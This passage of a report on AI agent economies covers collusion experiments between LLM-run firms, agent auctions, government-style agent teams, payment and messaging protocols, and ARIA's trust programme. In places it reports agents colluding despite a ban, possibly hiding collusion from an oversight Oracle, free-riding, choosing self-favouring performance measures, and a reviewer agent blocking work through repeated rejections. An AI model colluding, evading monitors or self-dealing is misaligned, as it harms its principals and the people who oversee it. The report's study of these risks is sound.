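It is less clear that the fines themselves caused the difference. In the enforced version, agents received a notice each round with their current standing and advice to "diversify across commodities". The written ban never changed, and agents had to judge for themselves whether they had broken it. The experiment lacked an obvious comparison, which is to send the same notices without collecting any fines. The researchers also tried several versions of the graph before settling on one for the final runs, and they describe no similar search for a better prompt.

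The scoring also favours the graph, because the Oracle checks for the same specialisation and dominance that determine the collusion level, so agents that learned to pass the Oracle's checks would automatically score well. The score wouldn't detect collusion between two firms that shared both products equally and produced less of each, although one of the Oracle's other signals might. The lower profits don't show whether customers were better off, because they partly reflect the fines.

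*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) overstates the result by calling the experiment proof that curbing such collusion requires strict enforcement. The evidence is that one written ban failed on three fairly small models from 2025. Stronger models might follow a ban more reliably, or they might be better at hiding collusion from the Oracle. The survey rightly notes that markets of two agents with a fixed procedure are very different from an open economy.

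### Who applies the rules

In the simulation, the researchers' program saw every quantity, applied the rules honestly and could deduct fines from a firm's profit. A real marketplace would need access to sales data and the authority to collect fines. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) notes that experiments on agent institutions generally rely on an honest referee of this kind.

Enforcement looks weaker when it depends on the agents. In the common-fund games where reasoning models contributed less, agents could pay to punish one another. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes how the reasoning models often avoided the group with sanctions and free-rode on others' contributions.

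Preventing a breach may work better than punishing it. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes a marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator guaranteed both sides of a trade. The guarantee worked better than sanctions that agents had to pay for, and better than a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. Escrow would serve the same purpose for the 200 chairs.

Agents that are allowed to design the rules may favour themselves. In an experiment by Anthropic, agents settled a turf war with a performance tournament that they ran themselves. The losers stood down, but the winner had chosen measures of performance that favoured itself.

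Competition authorities already fine cartels, so the governance graph mainly adds speed. The Controller's first sanction typically took effect around the fifth round, while a human investigation might take years. A marketplace could add such a system to its terms of use without any new institution between marketplaces. The system would be harder to apply to firms that sell through several marketplaces and divide customers among themselves.

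### Paying for a turn

The furniture makers have separate owners. In the other experiments that vary the rules, all the agents share a principal, so the results are better evidence about how to organise a team than about how agents with different principals can deal with one another.

In *Economy of Minds*, every agent runs on the same unchanged model. An agent consists of one prompt that decides when it should offer to act, another that tells it what to do, a fixed bid and a balance of virtual money. At each step of a task, the agents whose conditions apply enter an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first agent pays the system, and whoever completes the task collects the reward. For each turn, an agent's balance therefore changes by:

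reward + next agent's bid − its own bid

Suppose a planner bids $1, a worker bids $4 and a checker bids $7, and a correct answer earns $10. The planner pays $1 and receives $4 from the worker. The worker receives $7 from the checker, who collects the $10. Each ends up $3 richer, although only the checker received a reward directly. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses $7. The planner and the worker keep their money, but repeated wrong answers bankrupt the checker, and they lose the agent that was paying for their work.

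In the paper's main system, each new agent gets a fixed bid just above the highest competing one, which guarantees it a first try. This differs from the Kempner Institute's article, which describes agents estimating how well suited they are to a step and bidding accordingly. Agents that bid more than their work brings in go bankrupt. Profitable ones produce altered copies, which enter with slightly higher bids, so the surviving bids gradually approach the value of a turn. The researchers also let the language model choose bids, but fixed bids worked better.

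Specialists develop because agents also pay a regular rent. An agent that wins few auctions, or wins them and contributes little, runs out of money. The system then replaces it with an agent that uses a corrected version of its prompt or a variation on a successful one. In the science tasks, one agent started with four general instructions about doing derivations carefully. Its descendants ended up with eight, including instructions to compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns and to substitute the answer back into the original equations. These descendants had taken over checks that previously needed a separate agent.

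An agent with access to all four tools for financial research had no great advantage. After the researchers added it, it multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single copy, while specialists in company filings and web search spread. But the researchers had assigned each original agent a role or a single tool, so the market refined a division of labour that people had started.

The system did well in several areas:

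| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, with Llama 3.1 | 43.9% on average, 57.0% in the best run | 51.9% for one agent |
| Financial research | 52.5% on average, 65.0% in the best run | 45.0% for one agent |
| Scientific research | 8.5% on average, 20.0% in the best run | 1.8% on average, 5.0% in the best run, for agents that improve by sharing experience |
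| Chip design (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for one agent |
| Cost of moving data between clouds (lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 in the best run | 930 for a coding agent that improves its own programs |

The mathematics result is weaker than the Kempner Institute's article suggests. The 57% score that beat a single agent came from the best run, and the average run did worse than the single agent. The finance and science tests had only 20 tasks each, so the average advantage in each amounted to less than two tasks.

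The data-transfer task provides better evidence that the rules mattered. A group of agents that made as many attempts, but had no market to select among them, got the cost down only to 999. In finance, the auctions seem to matter less than the selection. Removing the auctions lowered the average from 52.5% to 48.0%, a difference of less than one task. The average fell to 26.0% without new agents to replace the bankrupt ones, and to 33.5% without copies of successful agents. Much of the gain may come from repeatedly improving the prompts, which a developer could do without virtual money. The prompt changes also mean that the agents did not stay the same, even though the model did.

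The market has no built-in protection against cartels either. The paper shows that payments between members of a cartel cancel out, so the cartel can survive as long as it doesn't lose money as a whole, and it can even become a monopoly.

### Seven governments and three models

Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, organised teams of agents like seven historical governments. Three were chains of specialists, and two added reviewers. In the Tang China version, a reviewer could send a plan back for revision, and in the American version, any of five reviewers could end the task. These reviewers had real power over the work, whereas naming a coordinator had made little difference to some coding teams. The Edo Japan version had groups working in parallel, and the Athens version had seven voters.

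The researchers tried each arrangement with three models on 23 fairly simple office tasks, such as managing a calendar or drafting an email. These are the average scores:

| Arrangement | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 31.1% | 21.7% | 63.8% |
| Qin-Han China (chain) | 79.5% | 30.2% | 65.3% |
| Soviet Union (chain) | 61.6% | 8.7% | 63.4% |
| Mongol Empire (chain) | 59.3% | 67.3% | 46.3% |
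| Tang China (review and revision) | 88.2% | 21.6% | 27.2% |
| United States (five reviewers) | 43.0% | 13.0% | 51.1% |
| Edo Japan (parallel groups) | 83.7% | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| Athens (voting) | 68.4% | 12.9% | 57.9% |

Each model had a different best arrangement, and the gap between best and worst was 57 to 61 percentage points. The Tang system was the best for MiniMax and the worst for Gemini. When the agents ran on Kimi, the Tang system's reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the 32-step limit without approval. A rule that corrects mistakes in one team can therefore stop a team that runs on a different model from getting its work done.

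On 104 harder tasks with many steps, the gaps shrank to between 8 and 12 points and the rankings changed again. The Soviet chain, which had been Kimi's worst arrangement on the office tasks, was now its best, at 55.5%. Fei and colleagues conclude that no arrangement is always best, and suggest that agents should switch between them as tasks and models change. Their figures also support the simpler choice of using the Qin-Han chain throughout, since it beat a single agent in all six combinations of model and test, though once by only 1.5 points.

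Each combination ran only once, so small differences may be chance. Besides their rules, the arrangements differed in their roles, prompts and number of agents, which ranged from one to ten. Some of the low scores also look odd. A single Kimi agent scored 21.7% on the office tasks, with zero on 18 of them, but 47.3% on the harder ones. The two tests may measure different skills, as the researchers think, or the software that ran the office tasks may have suited Kimi badly.

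Extra computation explains only some of the results. With MiniMax, the Tang team read and wrote about ten times as much text per task as the single agent it beat. But the American team used even more text and got less than half of Tang's score. With Gemini, the Edo team used slightly less text than a single agent and scored 24 points higher.

### A market, a manager and one model

Krishnan ran a smaller comparison in Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*, testing three arrangements on 15 handwritten tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis. In the first, a strong model worked alone. In the second, it acted as a hub, splitting each task among three workers, criticising their answers and revising the result. In the third, three models bid for each task. A judge assessed the winner's answer, and if the answer failed, another model could try. The models' reputations carried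 over to later tasks.

| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 |
| One model alone | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| Hub with three workers | 6.7 | $5.33 |

The hub cost four times as much as the market and did slightly worse. Krishnan attributes this to the manager having to know how to divide a task and put the pieces back together. The hub won one coding task, a clean-up job whose parts were easy to separate. The single model did better on coding tasks that required keeping track of a whole design.

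The market did best at reasoning, averaging 7.1 compared with 5.1 for the single model and 5.2 for the hub. But over five tasks, a lead of about two points per task adds up to about ten points, the maximum score for one task. One probability problem, which only the market runs got right, could therefore account for the whole lead. Krishnan acknowledges that the sample is small.

Krishnan attributes the market's success to independent second attempts by different models. Prices probably weren't the cause, because the models were bad at judging what they could do. Gemini models tended to overestimate themselves and GPT models tended to underestimate themselves. In 4 of the market's 15 coding runs, no model took the job. A better test of the market would give the single model the same judge and let it try again.

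Krishnan expects prices to become more useful as agents build up their own memories and tools. Fresh copies of one model have much the same information, so their bids reveal little. A furniture maker's agent, by contrast, may be the only one that knows the factory is idle in February.

Several larger comparisons give a single model more computation, and most of them favour the single model. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave single agents and groups the same amount of text to think with, and the single agents did as well as the groups or better on questions that require linking several facts. *PACE* (2026) pooled 360 comparisons between groups and single models that could produce several answers to choose from. The groups scored about five percentage points lower on average and won 24% of the comparisons.

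Some evidence does favor groups. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that groups scored 1.3 to 2.7 points higher than repeated sampling from one model at a similar cost, although *PACE* notes that the costs did not match exactly. *PACE* also describes results in which groups helped with financial searches that agents could run in parallel, but hurt performance in software and planning, where each step depended on the one before.

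## The protocols agents already use to communicate and pay

Krishnan's small market, in which models bid for tasks, resembles an older design. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described how computers working on parts of one problem could divide the work by negotiating. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) break the process into five stages. An agent recognises that it needs help with a task, announces the task, collects bids and awards the work to one bidder. The winner then does the work, and may subcontract parts of it in the same way.

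Smith's computers shared a goal, so none of them gained by exaggerating what it could do. But furniture makers competing for an order might well gain by exaggerating, and the protocol gives them no reason to be honest.

Later researchers tried to standardise the messages themselves. In 2000 the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) ratified a language in which every message carries a label for what it does, such as request, agree or refuse. FIPA also standardised the platform that agents run on, as *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) describes. The platform included a Directory Facilitator, where agents could list their services for others to find.

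FIPA defined its labels by the sender's state of mind. An agent could properly "inform" another of something only if the sender believed it, and the receiver had no way to check that. *LAP* (2026), a proposal for connecting agents to laboratory instruments, calls these definitions impractical to implement and verify. Agents also needed a shared ontology, a formal vocabulary that fixes what words like "chair" and "delivered" mean. According to *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025), the long-winded message format and the work of managing these vocabularies largely confined the standard to academic and defence projects. In the Agentcities experiment, agents that followed the standard still needed side agreements before they could work together.

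Language models have removed much of this difficulty. An agent can now read "stackable oak chair, seat height 45 cm" without a formal vocabulary and ask about anything unclear, so better models have replaced part of what FIPA tried to standardise. But *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) points out that the newer protocols, like FIPA's, standardise a message's envelope and leave the recipient to interpret its meaning. Two agents can exchange valid messages and still disagree about whether "delivery" includes carrying the chairs upstairs.

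Other researchers built rules into the software that carried the messages. In these electronic institutions, a designer used a tool called ISLANDER to specify the agents' roles and what each role could do. A second program, AMELI, passed messages between the agents and applied sanctions. In an auction, for example, it could block a bid on a lot that the auctioneer had not opened. The governance graph that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested on pairs of firms builds on this work. Joining an electronic institution commits a company to more than adopting a message format does, because the company's agents have to deal through the institution's software and accept the penalties it applies. Few companies had any use for such an institution, probably because few then had agents that dealt with strangers.

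### What exists in late 2026

The current protocols are simpler and reuse ordinary web technology. These are the main ones:

| Protocol | What it standardises | Origin | Current home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | How an agent finds and uses tools and data | Anthropic, November 2024 | Agentic AI Foundation |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | How agents describe themselves, exchange messages and hand over tasks | Google, April 2025 | Agentic AI Foundation |
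| x402 | How a program pays for an online service when it requests it | Coinbase, May 2025 | x402 Foundation |
| ERC-8004 | Public registries of agents, their reviews and checks of their work | Draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, August 2025 | Ethereum's standards process |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Proof that a user authorised an agent's purchase | Google, September 2025 | FIDO Alliance |

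The Agentic AI Foundation and the x402 Foundation both belong to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The FIDO Alliance is an industry association best known for standards that replace passwords.

MCP saves developers from connecting every agent to every tool separately. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes this as turning M × N connections into M + N. With 10 agents and 20 tools, developers build 30 connections instead of 200.

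With x402, a service answers a request with its payment terms and the web status code 402 ("Payment Required"). The agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. An intermediary verifies and settles the payment, typically in stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to an ordinary currency), and the service returns what the agent asked for. The restaurant chain's agent might buy a five-cent report on a supplier this way. It has to pay before it sees the report, so this order protects the seller better than the buyer. Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) described x402 as one of at least two standards competing for such payments.

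Identity is less settled. ERC-8004 gives each agent a blockchain token that links to a file describing the agent. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard led by Cloudflare, lets an agent sign its web requests so that a shop can distinguish it from an unknown bot. Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab has wider ambitions, and MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?* lists identity, discovery, registries and verification among its subjects. Heller's *Ekonomiku postavenou na AI agentech ovládne ten, od koho nepůjde odejít*, a Czech article about the project, explains that a web address leads to a server, but a buyer also needs to know what the agent there can do, whom it represents and whether its authority is still valid. NANDA is still a research initiative, and the Agentic AI Foundation lists several other discovery schemes in development.

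Most adoption figures count supporters, but a company can join a foundation without running any protocol. A2A has more than 150 supporting organisations, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), and the x402 Foundation started work in July with 40 members, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that the Agentic AI Foundation grew from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 in about eight months. Ecommerce Guide's *Agentic commerce protocols* warns that almost everything published on the adoption of agent shopping comes from vendors' announcements or consultants' projections.

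Named deployments are better evidence. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all support MCP, and Uber runs 60,000 agent tasks a week with it. Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant, Celia, to agents inside apps, and Tencent is connecting WeChat so that users can send messages and make calls through Celia. These deployments show that the protocols work at scale. However, Uber's agents serve one company and Huawei's serve one phone user, so they provide little evidence of how well the protocols serve principals who want different things.

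### Buying 200 chairs

Suppose the restaurant chain's purchasing manager wants 200 chairs by 1 March, will pay at most $42,000, and does not want to approve the final order in person. The steps below combine A2A with the version of AP2 for absent buyers, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and *Flow Examples*.

1. The manager reads the limits on a screen and signs them. AP2 calls the signed limits open mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. The screen must run on ordinary code, without a language model, so that the manager sees exactly what the mandates contain. They also include the agent's public key, so another agent that steals a copy can't use it. From here on, anyone who receives the relevant mandate can verify what the manager allowed.
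2. The chain's agent looks for suppliers. If it knows a furniture maker's website, it can find the maker's agent card at a standard address there. If it doesn't, it needs a search engine or a directory, which A2A does not supply.
3. The agent reads the card, which lists what the maker's agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Since March 2026 cards can carry a signature. A valid one shows that the card came from the holder of the maker's key and that nobody has altered it. It doesn't show that the factory can produce 200 chairs by March.
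4. The chain's agent asks for a quote, and the maker's agent opens a task with its own number and status, such as working, completed or rejected. Both sides can now follow the same request. They can also haggle in ordinary language, but A2A does not define negotiation, as *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) notes, so it has no standard way to mark an offer as binding.
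5. They settle on $40,000. The maker signs an order with the goods and the price, and the chain's agent signs closed mandates that authorise this particular order. Each closed mandate is tied to the order by a hash, a short code computed from the order's contents. If somebody changes 200 chairs to 180, the code no longer matches.
6. The agent sends the payment mandates to a credential provider, such as the chain's bank, which checks them against the manager's spending limits and issues a payment token. The agent passes the token to the maker along with the mandates for the goods. The maker checks that its order respects the manager's limits, its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that order, and both return signed receipts. If a limit is unclear, the maker can ask for the manager's direct approval.
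7. The chairs arrive, or they don't. If the chain had ordered a design file, the maker's agent could have returned it through A2A and marked the task as completed. For chairs, the receipts prove that the chain paid, but nothing in either protocol checks the lorry.

AP2's designers treat the shopping agent as a potential attacker and require ordinary code to do every check, so the protection does not depend on how capable or well behaved the model is. A careless or manipulated agent can still choose chairs the user dislikes, but it should not be able to spend $60,000 on them.

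A weakness is that the agent could use the same open mandate twice. AP2 forbids this unless the first attempt has failed, but the rule depends on the agent obeying it, and AP2 is designed on the assumption that the agent may not be trustworthy. A maker that receives a valid mandate can't tell whether another maker has just received it too. The credential provider is better placed to notice, because both payments would pass through it.

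Software may also fail to follow the specifications. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How does agentic commerce work* cites research from July 2026 that found 33 vulnerabilities across three agent shopping platforms. The attacks exploited weak checks in the payment process and worked no matter which model the agent used. A stronger model might find such flaws sooner, but a developer would still have to fix the payment system.

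### Who gets the last chairs

Suppose the maker has only 200 chairs left, and two chains want all of them. According to Aldridge, MCP lets an agent reach a resource, x402 lets it pay, and ERC-8004 helps others identify the agent. None of them determines who gets the resource when several agents want it, which Aldridge calls the missing layer.

The maker can decide for itself, by selling to the first buyer or the highest bidder, so the gap is smaller than it sounds for goods that have an owner. It matters more when nobody may sell the good, as with donated kidneys, or when everyone's agent joins the same queue. Selling to the first buyer also rewards speed. On stock exchanges, this led trading firms to spend heavily on beating their rivals by microseconds, and economists proposed collecting orders over short intervals and clearing each batch at a single price.

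But batches have drawbacks too. When the Taiwan Stock Exchange stopped using them in 2020, shares in small and mid-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, though individual investors in smaller companies lost more. It would be hard to write one allocation rule into a protocol for every market.

There is also a mathematical limit that neither smarter agents nor a better protocol can overcome. Suppose the chairs cost the maker $36,000 to produce and are worth $38,000 to the chain, but neither knows the other's figure. If the chain claims they are worth only $35,500 and the maker claims to need $38,500, they lose a deal that would have left them $2,000 better off between them. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when the possible costs and values overlap, no rule for two such traders can make every worthwhile trade happen, reward honesty, leave both sides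 free to walk away and work without a subsidy, all at once.

Good rules can still make up for very poor decisions. In a 1993 experiment that Aldridge recounts, simulated traders bid at random, except that they could not trade at a loss. In a standard two-sided auction, they captured nearly as much of the possible gains as human traders did. Aldridge warns that this may not carry over to AI agents, because random mistakes are independent, whereas agents running the same model may all make the same mistake.

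Aldridge's own remedy applies when sellers don't want to use price, such as in a limited release of headphones. Each shopper's agent reports how much the shopper cares about a few features, such as battery life and sound quality. A program finds the single scale on which the products differ most, scores shoppers and products on it, and matches them in order. The aim is for every shopper to do at least as well as in a lottery.

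The results so far suggest this is a narrow solution. In a simulation with ten shoppers and ten headphones, all the shoppers had mainstream tastes and wanted a better-than-average product. Only six products were better than average, so the program correctly reported that it could not satisfy everyone. After the researcher replaced four shoppers with ones who had unusual tastes, the program achieved 99.1% of the highest possible total value. Even then, one shopper did worse than in a lottery and could have gained by misreporting its preferences. Across 100 randomly generated markets, the program's feasibility test for a fair match succeeded in only 22.

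### Broken promises, disputes and reputations

The chain in the example paid in full before it received anything. The mandates and receipts are strong evidence of what the maker sold, but they don't force it to deliver. Escrow would help, and so might the cryptographically enforced contracts that ARIA hopes to develop. Developers can add such features to A2A through extensions, but *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) found that none of A2A's four official example extensions deals with governance.

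AP2 also specifies how to verify the evidence in a dispute. Someone recomputes the order's hash and checks that every mandate and receipt refers to the same order. This can settle whether the manager authorised 200 chairs, but not whether the chairs are defective. The specification leaves the process of resolving disputes to others.

Banks and card networks already have procedures for returning a buyer's money. AP2 was designed to work with cards first, so it may not need a new court for agents. A stablecoin payment usually has no bank in the middle that can reverse it, so a buyer might have to rely on the seller's goodwill or an ordinary lawsuit. No message format can determine which company is legally responsible for an agent's mistake.

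Reputation is harder to borrow from existing institutions. ERC-8004 has one registry for clients' feedback and another for independent checks of an agent's work, and Aldridge says the standard shows whether an agent has behaved well. That claim is too strong, because old reviews become less informative once the maker retrains its agent. The maker could also run many copies under one name, or register a new name after bad reviews.

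Attaching the reviews to the company would solve much of this. The chain mainly wants to know whether the maker delivers, and a furniture company can't escape its past reviews as easily as an agent can. But if the chain wants to know whether the maker's agent keeps information confidential, it needs a record of which version of the agent each review describes.

### Adding the missing pieces one at a time

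Perhaps nobody has to design all this as a whole. In O'Reilly Radar's *Missing Mechanisms for the Agentic Economy*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly lists what markets for agents still lack, including registries, a way to rank agents by quality as search engines rank websites, and some assurance that an assistant recommends the best supplier rather than the one that pays it most. The AI Disclosures Project's *Missing Mechanisms for the Human+AI Economy* describes such mechanisms as rules and incentives that determine who gets paid, who gets credit and who can take part.

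O'Reilly wants many developers to propose competing mechanisms and see which ones get adopted. The model is the early internet, where engineers who wanted a new standard had to produce working software and nobody could force others to use it. The resulting protocols did much better than those that telecommunications standards bodies had designed.

Agent protocols have so far developed partly through mergers and the reuse of existing standards. IBM merged its agent protocol into A2A in August 2025. A2A sends messages over existing web connections, and the Agentic AI Foundation argues that reusing established standards reduces the new infrastructure each developer has to build. Existing businesses have also shaped the protocols. OpenAI and Stripe introduced one for completing purchases inside ChatGPT, but in March 2026 OpenAI narrowed it to finding products, which left merchants more room to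 run their own checkouts.

This approach works best when everyone gains from compatibility, as with a message format. It works less well for a refund policy, because buyers and sellers want different ones and the side that loses has a reason to stay out. The internet also had some government help, since a company ran its original domain name registry under contract to a US government agency. O'Reilly accepts that agents' markets will eventually need institutions, some of which may themselves be protocols, to maintain standards.

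Early choices also tend to last. Email still runs on a protocol from 1982, which has outlived many competitors. A way to challenge a bad review could be difficult to add later if companies have already built their systems around protocols without one.

A more immediate danger is that the protocols stay open while a few companies control everything around them. This has already happened with payment credentials. AP2 can prove what a buyer authorised, but the limited card number that an agent uses to pay comes from Visa, Mastercard, American Express or Stripe. Each has its own system, and no open standard works across them. In *The Salesforce of agents won't be Salesforce*, O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss introduce an essay by Rodriguez and ask how to prevent such layers from becoming "proprietary chokepoints".

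O'Reilly's own examples show why this is a serious risk. Google's search rankings helped buyers and sellers find each other, but a single company designed them. O'Reilly argues that Google and Amazon later put paid results above better ones. An assistant that chooses furniture makers for thousands of restaurants could likewise choose makers that pay it over better ones, and the restaurants might never see the makers it left out.

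Neutral foundations reduce part of the risk, because no single company can rewrite A2A to suit itself, but the largest companies can still have the most influence. At launch, members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired the FIDO Alliance's group on how users delegate actions to agents, and members from Mastercard and Visa chaired its group on payments. These companies have good reasons to make purchases secure, but less reason to make it easy for customers to switch to a rival.

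This may matter most for reputation. If the furniture maker has earned five years of good reviews on one marketplace and can't take them elsewhere, the marketplace can raise its fees with little risk that the maker will leave. A shared format for reviews would be easy to write, but the marketplace with the most reviews would have the least reason to adopt it.

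## ARIA's Scaling Trust programme and contracts between agents

If the furniture maker's agent could prove its record to any buyer directly, the maker would depend less on the marketplace that holds its reviews. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, is spending nearly £50 million on such tools through its Scaling Trust programme. ARIA wants agents to find one another, negotiate and verify promises without a platform that sets the rules, charges the fees and sees everything. Kairos.fm's *Unbrokered Agent Coordination w/ Alex Obadia* (2026) is an interview with the programme's director about what would make such dealings secure when the agents' interests differ.

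ARIA says agents need three things before they can deal with one another on our behalf: alignment, so that they faithfully represent their principals; enough intelligence for the task; and coordination, which here includes negotiating with and checking up on agents that have competing aims. AI companies already work on the first two, so the programme concentrates on coordination. Its central claim is that researchers can make progress on coordination separately from the other two, even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents.

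In the chair purchase, the restaurant chain's bank refuses a $60,000 payment because the manager signed a limit of $42,000. The limit applies however clever or honest the agent is. ARIA hopes to extend this kind of protection to much more complicated dealings.

ARIA calls these arrangements contracts, and uses the word more broadly than lawyers do. It covers sales agreements, but also security protocols such as one that lets two hospitals count the patients they share without exchanging patient lists.

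### Proving a fact about a health record

Suppose a clinical trial wants people aged 40 to 65 who have type 2 diabetes and healthy kidneys. You are willing to prove that you qualify, but you don't want to hand over your medical record. Your agent would go through the four components in ARIA's plan:

1. It gathers your requirements and turns them into a security policy, a precise statement of what it may reveal. "Don't show them my record" is not precise enough. Even a plain yes tells the trial that you have diabetes, so the agent should check that you accept this. It also has to limit the number of questions. There are 26 possible ages from 40 to 65, so five well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to work out yours.
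2. It negotiates a shared policy with the trial's agent, which wants to see your latest kidney results. Your agent refuses, but offers a proof based on a record that your hospital signed in the past six months. They settle on a single yes or no, for this trial only.
3. A security reasoner turns the shared policy into a working protocol. ARIA describes four levels of skill, from an assistant that advises a human to a researcher that discovers new cryptography. The second level, which combines known tools, would probably be enough here.
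4. Your agent reports back with evidence you can check. The trial learned that you meet its criteria and received nothing else.

Such an arrangement currently takes specialist software and a custom legal agreement, which a large drug company can afford but a small clinic can't. ARIA wants agents to be able to set up these arrangements in seconds.

However, the proof covers only what the hospital wrote, so if the hospital recorded the wrong diagnosis, you would be proving something false. The protocol also has to tie the record to you, because otherwise you could use a friend's record.

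### What the technology adds and what it costs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. Your friend shows you both, hides them, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

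Modern systems do something similar for calculations. For the trial, the calculation would check the hospital's signature, your age, your diagnosis and your kidney results, and the trial's agent would learn only that everything passed. The main drawback is that producing a proof takes far more computing power than the calculation itself. ARIA says programmable cryptography, the family of tools that includes these proofs, is not yet practical for many applications.

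Secure hardware is faster than cryptography. Some chips have a sealed area where a program can process data that even the computer's owner can't read. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. Your record and the trial's criteria would go in, and only the yes or no would come out. But you have to trust the chip's maker, and an attacker with physical access may be able to extract the chip's secrets. ARIA therefore suggests using hardware now for low-stakes dealings. For high stakes, it suggests cryptography wherever the calculation is light or the parties can tolerate the extra computation.

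Secure hardware has already let two organisations work together without sharing their secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the auditor AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google never saw, without access to the model's weights. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results, but it still had to trust Google for part of the process.

Attestation could also help programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code, because it can confirm that the code they read is the code that runs. It does less for language models, because even when an attestation shows which model is running, nobody can tell from its billions of parameters whether it will act as agreed.

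An agent makes a credible commitment by binding itself to a future action in a way that others can verify. One method is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it when certain conditions are met. In an example from *The Agent Economy* (2026), one agent deposits payment for a computing job, another does the job and submits a cryptographic proof, and the program checks the proof and pays. Neither agent has to trust the other, but the buyer has to tie up its money in advance, and neither can back out if the code contains a mistake.

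Some commitments are harder to secure than ARIA's examples suggest. In one example, a lender proves that it has deleted your financial history after deciding on your loan. A program inside a sealed chip can delete its own copy, but if an employee ever saw the history on a screen, the lender can't prove that nobody photographed it. The lender's promise is believable only if the history never leaves the chip.

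ARIA rates the current technology at about 3 to 5 on a nine-point readiness scale, roughly between a laboratory demonstration and a test in realistic conditions. The programme aims for 7, a prototype that works in its real setting.

### Agents that write their own contracts

ARIA first funded short exploratory projects, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026. In one, Samuele Marro, Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa studied whether agents that don't trust each other can design rules for their dealings and then follow them. Marro explains in ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* that pairs of agents negotiated useful contracts in seconds, when people might take months, then wrote them as code and enforced them as smart contracts.

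Marro overstates the case in saying that such enforcement "cannot be undermined". A smart contract is hard to stop, but it will run just as reliably if its code misstates the agreement or receives false information. The account shows that agents can do this but gives no success rates. Marro next wants to try groups of 10, 100 or 1,000 agents.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed test, a game in which two copies of a model try to cross a small board of red and blue squares. Entering a square uses up a chip of the same colour. One player starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue ones. A player who reaches the far corner scores 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and a player who doesn't gets nothing.

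On some boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs Red's help. Suppose Red can finish with 70 points while Blue is stuck on zero. If Red helps Blue with one square, Red drops to 65 and Blue can finish with 75. Red has no reason to do this unless it gets something in return. If Blue promises Red 10 points, both gain, with Red on 75 and Blue on 65. But Blue would hand over the points only after finishing, when it no longer needs Red. A contract solves this by making the software transfer the points automatically.

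Wyse and colleagues compared contracts written as code with contracts in ordinary language. For the ordinary-language contracts, a judge model read the whole negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the next move. The agents did poorly on boards where one player depended on the other, and contracts could improve joint results beyond what ordinary trading achieved. The judge was highly accurate, so machines may be able to enforce contracts that aren't written as code.

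However, the software saw every move, and a player that lacked a chip it had promised to supply scored zero. Enforcement in real markets is rarely this reliable. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are also well behind the best current ones. Stronger models might negotiate better contracts, or find more loopholes in them.

### A language that includes motives

ARIA also funded a short project on formally verifiable coordination, led by Kiran Gopinathan at Basis, a research institute in New York. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a programming language for agreements between self-interested agents.

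Pact builds on choreographic programming, in which a single program describes what every participant does. In the standard example, a buyer sends a book's title, the seller replies with a price, and they trade if the price is within the buyer's budget. Software splits this program into one for the buyer and one for the seller. Every message has a recipient waiting for it, so the two can never get stuck waiting for each other. But the program doesn't include the reasons either of them would want to take part.

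Pact marks the points where an agent makes a choice, such as what price to ask. It also records what each agent cares about, such as the quality of the book, and lists the facts that neither agent controls but each has its own beliefs about. These additions turn the protocol into a game, so software can work out how self-interested players would behave.

Suppose a good copy of a book is worth £20 to you and a bad one £4, and you think each is equally likely. Only the seller knows which it is. If you assume that a high price means a good copy, you will be willing to pay £15. A seller with a bad copy will notice this and also ask £15. You then can't judge the copy by its price, and it is worth £12 to you on average, so it makes sense to refuse.

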